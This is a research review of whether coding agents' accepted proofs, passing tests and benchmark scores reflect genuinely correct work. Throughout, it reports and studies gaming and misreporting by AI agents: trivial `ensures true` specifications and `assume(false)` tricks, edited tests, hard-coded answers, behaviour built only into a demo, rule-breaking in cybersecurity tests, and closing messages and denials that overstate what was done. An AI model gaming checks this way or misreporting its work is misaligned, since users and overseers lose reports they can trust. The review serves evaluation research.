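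Only about 1.5% of accepted files had completely trivial contracts. But a workflow can get more files accepted while producing worse specifications, even with the same model. When the AutoVerus and StarVerus workflows both used GPT-4o with example solutions in the prompt, the verifier accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's files and 73.4% of StarVerus's, yet 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

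These results come from small, self-contained tasks and from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may write better contracts, but Verus would still accept a weak one.

### Carelessness or cheating

A vacuous proof can look like cheating, because writing `ensures true` is the easiest way to get past a verifier. The failures that Yan and colleagues analysed were mostly of other kinds. They trained small models to add specifications to existing Dafny code, then examined 115 failures of a model with 3 billion parameters:

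| Kind of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification weaker than the reference | 60 | 52.2% |
| Specification that Dafny couldn't verify | 51 | 44.3% |
| Trivial specification | 4 | 3.5% |

Three of the trivial specifications were `ensures true`, and the fourth stated that something equals itself.

The 3.5% doesn't measure how often a model would cheat if cheating were rewarded, because the 115 failures come from a model trained with a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Before Yan and colleagues added that reward, they rewarded models only for valid syntax and passing the verifier, and some models wrote postconditions such as `500 <= 5000`.

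The "weak" category is also less clear than it sounds, because it depends on references written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example about weather data, the generated precondition required humidity and pressure to be non-negative. The reference required every value, including humidity, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes no sense as a limit on humidity.

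The direction of the errors is better evidence on whether models were cheating. A cheating model would make its postconditions too weak rather than too strong, because stronger ones are harder to prove. Yet 44.3% of the failures that Yan and colleagues analysed were specifications that Dafny couldn't verify. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well agents turn written problems into Verus specifications, found some specifications that accepted wrong outputs and others that rejected correct ones. Agents also got fewer specifications right on harder problems. These results suggest that many of the errors come from difficulty with writing specifications.

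But models do sometimes cheat. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models finished specifications and asked for code and proofs. Their software rejected known tricks, such as adding `assume(false)`, which lets a verifier prove anything. They designed it partly around cheating they had found in their own experiments. When they inspected a sample of the accepted solutions by hand, they found no further cheating, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In Dafny, models gave trivial solutions when the specification was weak, which Bursuc and colleagues considered correct behaviour. A text search that catches `assume(false)` can't detect a weak specification, because there is no forbidden text to find.

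Carelessness is harder to distinguish from inability than from cheating, because a model that doesn't try to write a strong specification and one that can't will both produce a weak one.

### Automatic checks for vacuous proofs

The simplest vacuity checks look for suspicious text. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems written in Lean, searches for eleven patterns. One matches theorems whose conclusion is just `True`. Another matches files that define the central concept as `True`, which makes a theorem about it empty even though the theorem looks normal.

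Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, and they make a proof worthless because anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about an infinite word that repeats with a certain shortest period. An early Lean version assumed that the word does not repeat with period 0. But every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so this assumption is always false. One model proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from it, without doing any of the intended mathematics.

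One way to look for such contradictions is to ask the verifier to prove something false. Silva and colleagues add the line `assert false` to the end of a test program that calls the function. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other. If Dafny fails to prove it, the solver may have missed a contradiction.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test whether a finished proof depends on its conclusion. They replace the conclusion with a placeholder that the proof has no information about, then rerun the proof. A genuine proof should fail, because its steps led to the original conclusion. If the proof still works, it would work for any conclusion, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other.

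This check caught an error that every other method in the comparison missed, including several that used language models as judges. The theorem was about the points where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero. The source orders these points by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version ordered them by their real part (their horizontal position). Some of the points have positive real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so no point can come first, and the list that the theorem assumed can't exist.

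Replacing the conclusion with a placeholder doesn't catch every vacuous proof. In a proof that "A implies A", such as the one about window sizes from Luu's Verus runs, the assumption supplies the conclusion, so the proof fails once the conclusion is replaced, and the check doesn't flag it. Mei and Douglas also flag theorems that Lean can prove with its most basic automatic methods, which would probably catch this case. But some correct theorems are easy to prove too. On a set of statements from research projects, 8 of the 12 alarms from their vacuity checks were false.

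A specification that is too weak can still pass all of these checks. For example, a proof that the ladder function never returns a negative number has consistent assumptions and a meaningful conclusion. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, look for weak specifications with mutation testing, using the verifier in place of the tests. They ran the tool on 794 real-world Dafny programs, inspected some of the undetected faults by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

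Silva and colleagues can also prove that a specification is strong. Their test program calls the function twice with the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny analyses a call using only the function's contract, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the contract allows a single result.

But a contract can allow only one result and still require the wrong one. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that should remove the first element of an array, but whose contract requires it to remove the last. Their benchmark contains 182 Dafny examples in which the contract does not match the written request, and Dafny verifies all of them.

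To find such mismatches, their tool has one model describe the contract in plain English without access to the request, and a second model compare the description with the request. On the Dafny examples, the tool correctly classified 93% of cases, averaged over matching and mismatched pairs. A single model given both the contract and the request scored 84%, or 89% when also given a list of what to look for.

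## Do agents' own tests and reviews tell them when they are wrong?

A passing test or an accepted proof shows only that the code meets whatever somebody chose to check. Agents write tests that cover a lot of code, often more than people's tests do. But when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, a pass is weak evidence that the code does what the user asked. Agents that review finished code are only slightly better than chance at telling correct implementations from wrong ones.

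### How a large test suite can pass and detect nothing

Take an invented function, `total`, that adds up the prices in an order and then calls another function, `discount`, which should take 10% off orders over 100. By mistake, `discount` also takes 10% off orders of exactly 100, so an order of 60 and 40 costs 90 instead of 100. All four of these tests pass:

| Weakness | What the test does | Why it passes |
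|---|---|---|
| Weak assertion | Checks that the order of 60 and 40 costs more than 0 | 90 is more than 0 |
| Copied expected value | Checks that the order costs 90, because the code returned 90 when the agent ran it | The mistake has become the expected answer |
| Excessive mocking | Replaces `discount` with a stand-in (a mock) that always returns 100, then checks that the total is 100 | The faulty code never runs |
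| Passes on a stub | Checks that an empty order costs 0 | Any function that returns 0 would pass |

Together, the tests execute every line of both functions, so a coverage report would show 100%. The test with the copied value does the most damage, because it will fail as soon as someone fixes the bug. Mocks are useful for some purposes, such as testing a program without sending real emails. The studies below measured other weaknesses, so it is unclear how often agents overuse mocks.

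To find vacuous tests, researchers replace the real code with stubs, which are functions that do nothing or only return a default value, and see which tests still pass. If `total` became a stub that returns 0, only the test with the empty order would still pass. The other three would fail, although none of them can detect the discount bug. The share of tests that are too weak is therefore at least as large as the share that pass on stubs.

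### Agents' tests for working code

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real open-source projects. Each task describes in ordinary language what the agent should test. The agent has to find the relevant code, add tests and submit a list of them. An attempt succeeds only if it passes three checks:

- A language model confirms that the list matches the tests the agent added.
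- The tests pass on the working code and fail after a stub replaces the relevant part (the mutation check).
- A language model confirms that the tests cover every scenario that experienced engineers had marked as essential.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 44% of attempts, and the weakest model in 19%. Leaving out one essential scenario is enough to fail an attempt, so the tests in a failed attempt are not always vacuous. Models passed the mutation check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they covered all the essential scenarios. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones probably do better, since each Claude Opus release from 4.1 to 4.7 improved on the last.

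When the best models failed the mutation check, it was usually because a test looked thorough but had weak assertions. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that applies a rule to the messages in a mailbox. It used messages that the program had already handled, so the correct behaviour was to do nothing. The test checked that the function returned 0 and that both messages were still there, but a stub that returns 0 would also pass. The tests in the engineers' own solution used cases where something should change, such as a rule that deletes two of three messages. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that agents tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay the same.

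Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, compared newer agents with people. They removed the tests from 240 open-source projects, each with at most 10,000 lines of code, and told three agents to write new ones. They then replaced the body of every function with a stub and counted the tests that still passed:

| Vacuous tests | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | People |
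|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| C++ | 14.5% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Rust | 15.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| All projects | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

Agents and people wrote vacuous tests at about the same rate. On average, the agents' rate was half a percentage point lower, well within the margin of error. Rates were lowest in Python for everyone, which the stubs may partly explain. Python stubs returned `None`, which few tests would accept. Some C++ and Rust stubs returned a default value that could happen to be correct, like the 0 for an empty order.

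On broader measures, agents' tests did better than people's. They executed between 87.3% and 92.6% of the lines of code, compared with 76.2%, and caught between 72.4% and 81.8% of small inserted faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, compared with 62.5%. Some of this lead came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote 299 per project, compared with Codex's 47, but each of its tests covered only 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 3.7 for Cursor, 8.5 for people and 11.6 for Codex. The lead shrank as projects grew, and on the largest ones Codex's tests were only about as good as people's.

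In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) collected 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's, and used a program to analyse the Python code. The program classified an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it checked only that a result existed. It classified 85.4% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of people's as strong. This small gap may come from the classification, because the program couldn't classify 11.6% of agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of people's. Agents' files had almost twice the variety of edge cases, such as zeros and empty lists, but also more code that can make a test pass or fail unpredictably, such as code that reads files or draws random numbers.

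However, a strong assertion can still be useless. GPT-5.4's check that the mailbox function returned exactly 0 would count as strong, but it couldn't distinguish the real function from a stub.

The good scores in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* also depend on the code being mostly right. All 240 projects had passed their developers' tests, so an expected answer copied from the code's output was usually right. Inserting faults can't reveal mistakes copied from the code into the tests, because the method treats the code's current behaviour as correct.

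Pasternak and colleagues found signs of this problem even in these projects. In 75 (11.1%) of the 675 Codex runs they examined, the agent kept a test with an unsound expected result. Some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong. In others, the agent accepted whatever the code returned for malformed input, or weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. In 376 runs (55.7%), the agent did not try to measure coverage, so it could see that its tests passed but not which code they left untested.

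### Twenty requests in a row

In the benchmark from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents had to judge code they had written themselves. The researchers turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each, which reproduce changes the developers made over time. A language model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, and the agent never sees those tests. It receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous request, without learning whether its earlier work passed. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests that still apply.

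Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. They completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a subset of 58 chains, none of the four models tested completed more chains in Codex or either of two other harnesses than in the simple harness used for the main results.

*BOBA* reports a 95% success rate for requests taken one at a time, but 66% to 84%, depending on the model, for requests within chains. The rates differ mainly because a request within a chain counts as complete only if no failure from an earlier request remains. The 95% appears to describe requests that start from sound code, since agents completed 93% to 97% of requests when they built on the developers' own work. If an agent gets request 11 of 20 wrong, never repairs it, and does the other 19 correctly, it has done 95% of the requests correctly but scores 50%, because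 requests 11 to 20 all count as failed. In the actual runs, 18% of requests counted as failed only because of an older failure, and 9% added a new one.

The fall from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that one mistake leads to others. If every request had an independent 5% chance of failing, 36% of 20-request chains would have no failures (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358). In the experiment, just under 40% of attempts got through without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The completion rate was higher, at 51%, because agents sometimes repaired a failure before the end. Separate experiments provide the evidence that mistakes make later work harder.

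### How a silent miss affects later requests

A silent miss is a request that the agent submits as complete although the hidden tests for it fail. After a silent miss, the five models tested failed the next request 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after work that had passed. These rates exclude failures carried over from the miss itself.

Some of this gap arises because harder requests tend to follow a miss. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave three of the models the same requests again, this time on the developers' correct code:

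| Failure rate on the next request | After a silent miss | On the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Faulty code clearly made the next request harder for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. For Fable 5, the difference was within the margin of error. Who had written the code mattered much less. Once an agent's code had passed the hidden tests, the agent built on it nearly as well as on the developers' code, with an average drop of one percentage point.

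In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure broke existing behaviour, and most of these failures undid something the agent had built for an earlier request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators (labels that change what a function does) to a library for command-line programs. Two of them had to register a new command when used alone. The next request asked for all three to work together on one function. The agent saw that the decorators had only just appeared in the project, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them so that they worked together. All 41 of the project's visible tests for that part passed, but the two decorators no longer registered a command when used alone, and the hidden tests for this failed for the rest of the chain.

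Agents rarely undid such damage. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again later.

### Why passing tests made little difference

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, almost as often as submissions overall (8.6%). In 59% of the silent misses, a test run had passed before the agent submitted.

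Testing may have helped agents find and fix many mistakes before submitting. The figures can't show how much it helped, because nearly every agent ran tests and there is no untested group to compare with. But once an agent is ready to submit, a passing test run adds almost no information about whether the work is right.

This is likely because an agent bases its code and tests on the same reading of the request. If it overlooks a requirement, it writes neither the code nor a test for it. The project's existing tests can't catch the omission, because they cover behaviour from before the request. Writing tests from the request alone, before seeing any code, is also unreliable. When four models did this, only 30% to 56% of their test suites accepted the developers' correct code.

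Existing tests can also mislead an agent. In another chain, requests 2 and 3 required a library to write names without a colon after them, and Claude Fable 5 did this correctly. Two old tests in the project still expected the colon, because the developers' updated versions were hidden. While working on request 4, which was unrelated, the agent saw the two tests fail, added the colon and reported "All 87 tests pass". The library then no longer met requests 2 and 3.

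Sometimes the agent's own test output showed the problem. The researchers drew 300 silent misses from earlier runs of five models, in which each chain was a single conversation that ended at the first failure. In at least 43 of these misses (14.3%), the agent's test output listed a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when it last appeared. The true share may be higher, because agents often print only a summary. Better tests would not have prevented these misses, because the agent submitted despite having the evidence.

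Some failures may be due to the benchmark. A language model re-examined suspicious cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The true rate of mistakes is therefore probably somewhat lower than the scores suggest, though no person has yet reviewed the model's judgements or the requests.

### Reviewing finished code

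Luu's agents had mostly audited their code in the same session in which they wrote it. *BOBA* tested reviewers that started fresh, and they did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers took wrong implementations from the chains and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models judged the code without knowing who had written it, and they could write and run tests before deciding. They were right in 53% of 21,800 reviews, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time because half of the implementations were correct.

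As reviewers, the Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most implementations, including 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong implementations, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting only 8% of correct implementations, but it still accepted 77% of wrong ones.

The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models.

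The test was hard for reviewers because every wrong implementation had already passed its author's own checks, so obvious mistakes were probably rare. Reviewers might do better on ordinary code, but a reviewer is most useful for catching mistakes the author missed.

### One message from outside

The researchers also tested how much agents improve when someone else notices the mistake. Whenever the agent's code failed hidden tests for the current request or an earlier one, the agent received the current request again in a new conversation, with a message that external verification had failed. The message didn't name the failing tests or describe the mistake. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

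Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and it exceeded the margin of error for seven of the ten models. In a related experiment, the next request was no more likely to fail after a successful repair than after work that had passed the first time. Starting a new conversation on the faulty code without the message did not help.

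The repairs also caused new damage. The share of attempts in which a working test broke at some point rose from 35% to 41% on average. It rose by 3 to 9 points for every model, but the increase was larger than the margin of error for only four. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent having to repair code without the conversation in which it wrote it, so it must first work out again what the code does.

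Naming the failing tests helped the agent more than repeatedly saying that something was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 made a successful repair in 16.8% of cases after one message saying only that something was wrong, and in 28.8% when that message was sent up to four times. When the message named the failing tests, sending it once led to a repair in 44.5% of cases. It also led to larger changes, and 12.0% of these repair rounds broke a working test, compared with 7.2% after the less specific message.

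Rare false alarms did little harm. In runs that kept each chain in a single conversation, rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points for the two models tested. Rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit.

The gain from 51% to 59% depends on hidden tests that triggered the message after nearly every mistake, and most users don't have such tests. A person who tries the program after each request will notice only some of the mistakes, but can describe what went wrong.

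## Does a passing score mean the requested work was delivered?

Hidden tests catch mistakes that agents' own tests miss, but an agent can still pass them without building what the user asked for. In an experiment at Microsoft, agents passed all or nearly all of 222 hidden tests, yet in most of those runs part of the requested library was unused or missing.

### A library and its demo

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, built for the web framework React. The table lets users sort and resize columns, select rows, and move between cells with the keyboard. The agents had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a library that other developers could use on their own pages. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos".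 The original code served as the specification, so its behavior settled anything the instructions left unclear.

The 222 tests operate the table in a browser and check that it behaves like the original, which passes all of them. A library component does nothing until a page displays it, so the tests run on a demo, a small application that is supposed to display the library's components. The deciding constraint was that the library should contain the table's behaviour, but the tests check only what happens on the demo's pages.

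Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- The agent had no access to the tests and had to verify its work in its own way.
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions called them "a development aid, not … the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, but the instructions left out this warning. They told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

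An agent that ran the tests saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but couldn't read the test's code.

### Checking whether the demo used the library

The researchers then audited four parts of each table that have to remember something, such as which rows the user has selected. These were selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. Each part received one of three verdicts:

- **In use:** the demo calls the library's code.
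- **Dead:** the library has working code for this part, but the demo contains its own version and never calls the library's.
- **Absent:** the library has no code for this part, or only draws it on the screen, and the behaviour exists only in the demo.

The verdicts were checked with no-op ablation, which means replacing the library's code for one part with a stub that does nothing and rerunning that part's tests. If the demo depends on the library, some tests should fail. For example, one Claude run and one GPT run had passed all 29 resizing tests. After the replacement, 12 of the 29 failed in the Claude run, but all 29 still passed in the GPT run because its demo calculated the column widths itself.

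Ma and colleagues did this for all 12 dead parts, and the test results never changed. In the three parts in use that they tested for comparison, between 7 and 15 tests failed. Here are the results of all 18 runs:

| Model | Condition | Tests passed (of 222) | Dead or absent parts (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
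| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

You can't tell from the scores which runs delivered a library. One GPT run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library. Four Claude runs passed all 222 tests with every audited part in use.

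A dead part may still work if a developer uses it, but the tests never ran it, so the score is no evidence that it does. An absent part is worse for the developer, who has to write the sorting or selection again.

The agents didn't mention the problem in their closing messages. The GPT agent that produced the single file reported "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and "222 passed". Another GPT agent listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among its additions. Ma and colleagues count this as claiming a library that the code doesn't contain. That seems too harsh, since the services existed but the demo never used them.

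### What access to the tests changed

Without the tests, agents built real but incomplete libraries, which missed between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote unit tests, but these didn't cover interactions such as dragging a column's edge. One Claude agent, whose library missed 33 behaviours, considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

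Access to the tests therefore helped agents finish the table, and in four Claude runs every audited part still stayed in the library. But none of the six Claude agents with the tests wrote their own unit tests or included the file needed to publish an Angular library, although they worked for 65 to 221 minutes. All three Claude agents without the tests did both, and they worked for only 17 to 27 minutes.

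One GPT agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It opened their help text once, built a library in about nine minutes and stopped without writing a demo. Ma and colleagues later scored the library with their own demo, and it passed 161 tests, in the same range as the libraries built without access to the tests. They conclude that agents put the behaviour in the demo because they use the tests, and that access alone isn't enough.

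That conclusion rests on one run, and the audit couldn't have found a dead part in it, because the agent's work had no demo to hold a second copy. Nor could it have found one in the six runs without access to the tests, because the researchers wrote those demos by hand and made them call the library. An absent part was still possible, and one of the six libraries lacked code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, although the audit lists its keyboard navigation as in use. The zeros in the "no tests" rows are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Agents with access to the tests also had to provide a demo with particular page names, and code written directly in that demo was enough to make the tests pass.

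GPT-5.5 had dead or absent parts in five of its six runs with access, and Claude in two of six. With so few runs, this difference could be chance. If both models were equally prone to the problem, GPT-5.5 would account for at least five of the seven affected runs about one time in eight. Both of Claude's affected runs came from the condition without the warning, which would happen by chance one time in five. Ma and colleagues studied one task and two agents, and they do not establish how common the problem is.

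They also argue that this isn't reward hacking, because a correct library passes every test and the agents couldn't read the tests' code to find a flaw. A sceptic could answer that the tests are flawed because a demo without a library also gets full marks. It is harder to establish whether the agents knowingly took advantage of that. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four parts. But a Claude agent wrote that it would "make sure every story matches the test names exactly" (a story is a demo page) and then kept all four parts in use. Ma and colleagues think the agents may have gamed a check they knew to be incomplete, or may not have noticed that the library was missing.

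### Example cases and the rest of the requirement

A larger benchmark found the same gap in work that an agent's users would run directly. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks to build or improve another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten tasks were to build a new agent, and ten were to add features to an existing one. In these 20 tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and it could submit drafts to get scores and feedback on the examples. The finished product then had to handle six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. A language model graded the results against criteria taken from the requirement.

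Five models, all running in Codex, made one attempt at each task. The 50 attempts to build a new agent averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of them scored zero. Eleven attempts finished with at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of the eleven had hard-coded its two examples.

Part of this gap is by design, because the hidden cases tested things the examples did not. But the agents could read about those things in the requirement, so the gap also shows how easily an agent can do well on the checked part and miss the rest. In eight of ten attempts by the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to add a feature, the finished product still violated a requirement that the feedback had identified as violated.

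The remaining five tasks asked for a higher score on an existing benchmark. The visible and hidden cases came from the same pool, yet the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers kept the version with the best visible score, which favours versions that were lucky on those cases. But some agents had clearly fitted their work to the visible cases. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to match each request to prepared instructions for the visible categories. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

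Many failures look more like inability than proxy satisfaction. Of the 270 hidden-case runs of newly built agents that Wang, Qian and colleagues traced, 157 failed basic validity checks, nearly all because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. Other failures were silent. One documentation tool passed every validity check and reported its run as complete, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case. Reviewing the source code didn't reliably expose such failures. Leaving aside the weakest model, a language-model reviewer gave about the same marks to products that scored zero as to the others.

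Visible checks helped here, as they did in the table experiment. In a smaller comparison with three attempts per condition, PDF translators built without examples all scored zero on the hidden cases. They averaged 34.3 with two examples and 33.2 with four. A tool that turns documents into slides averaged 4.2 with no examples, 33.5 with two and 15.2 with four. The first two examples seem to have given the agents information they needed, possibly how the product had to start and what it had to return. Individual scores vary too much to tell whether further examples do harm. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in repeated attempts at one task.

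### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The maintainers of a shared software project decide whether to merge a change into the code, and passing tests is only one of the things they look for. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with readiness to merge on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

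All four passing attempts had inadequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems such as formatting errors, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original maintainers took to do a whole task. These were METR's rough judgements, and both projects have unusually high standards.

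For METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes themselves, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

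FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, now grades newer models by a similar standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode* in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which criteria it meets and how much weight each has.

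Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on requirements that the request doesn't spell out. For example, a request might describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough agent should fix both. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a user wants. Scores fell for all eight models it compared across versions:

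| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of unstated requirements alone. The 45.5% score also isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change scores nothing unless it clears every blocking criterion, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared them all in at least 45.5% of attempts. The true figure is probably higher, because many of those changes would have lost marks elsewhere. It is also debatable whether an agent has failed a task if it missed something nobody asked for. Cognition answers that its thoroughness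 criteria cover only what an agent could work out from the request and the existing code.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also get a passing score by reward hacking. To measure this, *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from 2025, altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written request. For example, the request might be for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to return false for 7. An agent that follows the request fails the test, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that returned the expected answer only for the tested input.

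The cheating rates depended heavily on the tasks and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similarly altered set of short programming problems. On another set of short problems, stricter instructions lowered its rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and report any test that conflicted with the request.

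In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models did not admit to cheating when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum estimates, because a language model did the counting and may have missed cases.

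Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a company that tests AI safety, includes a reward-hacking test with results for 20 models. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report from Ukraine, adds the rates for Claude and Grok:

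| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

### Honest agents can still miss the point

A low cheating rate doesn't mean an agent delivers what the user wanted. METR's 2025 comparison provides direct evidence, although from an old model. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the original human solution online, and checked that the agent hadn't tailored its code to the tests in the others. The four passing attempts involved no cheating, but none was ready to merge.

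Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, shows a similar gap between cheating and failure. It cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but scored only 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 and failed to complete a third of the 20-request chains in *BOBA*. If it cheated at the same rate on those tasks, preventing cheating could improve only about one attempt in 25. Most of its failures would have another cause, such as inability or a missed requirement.

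Cheating rates also don't appear to predict how often an agent builds to the test. In AISI's study, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The two models differed much more in the table experiment, where five of GPT's six runs with access to the tests had dead or missing parts, compared with two of Claude's. The tasks were very different and the second comparison covers few runs, so this is only a hint that the two problems have different causes.

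A cheating rate can fall while the work gets worse. When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests from the agents, cheating dropped to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks because they had lost useful information about their mistakes.

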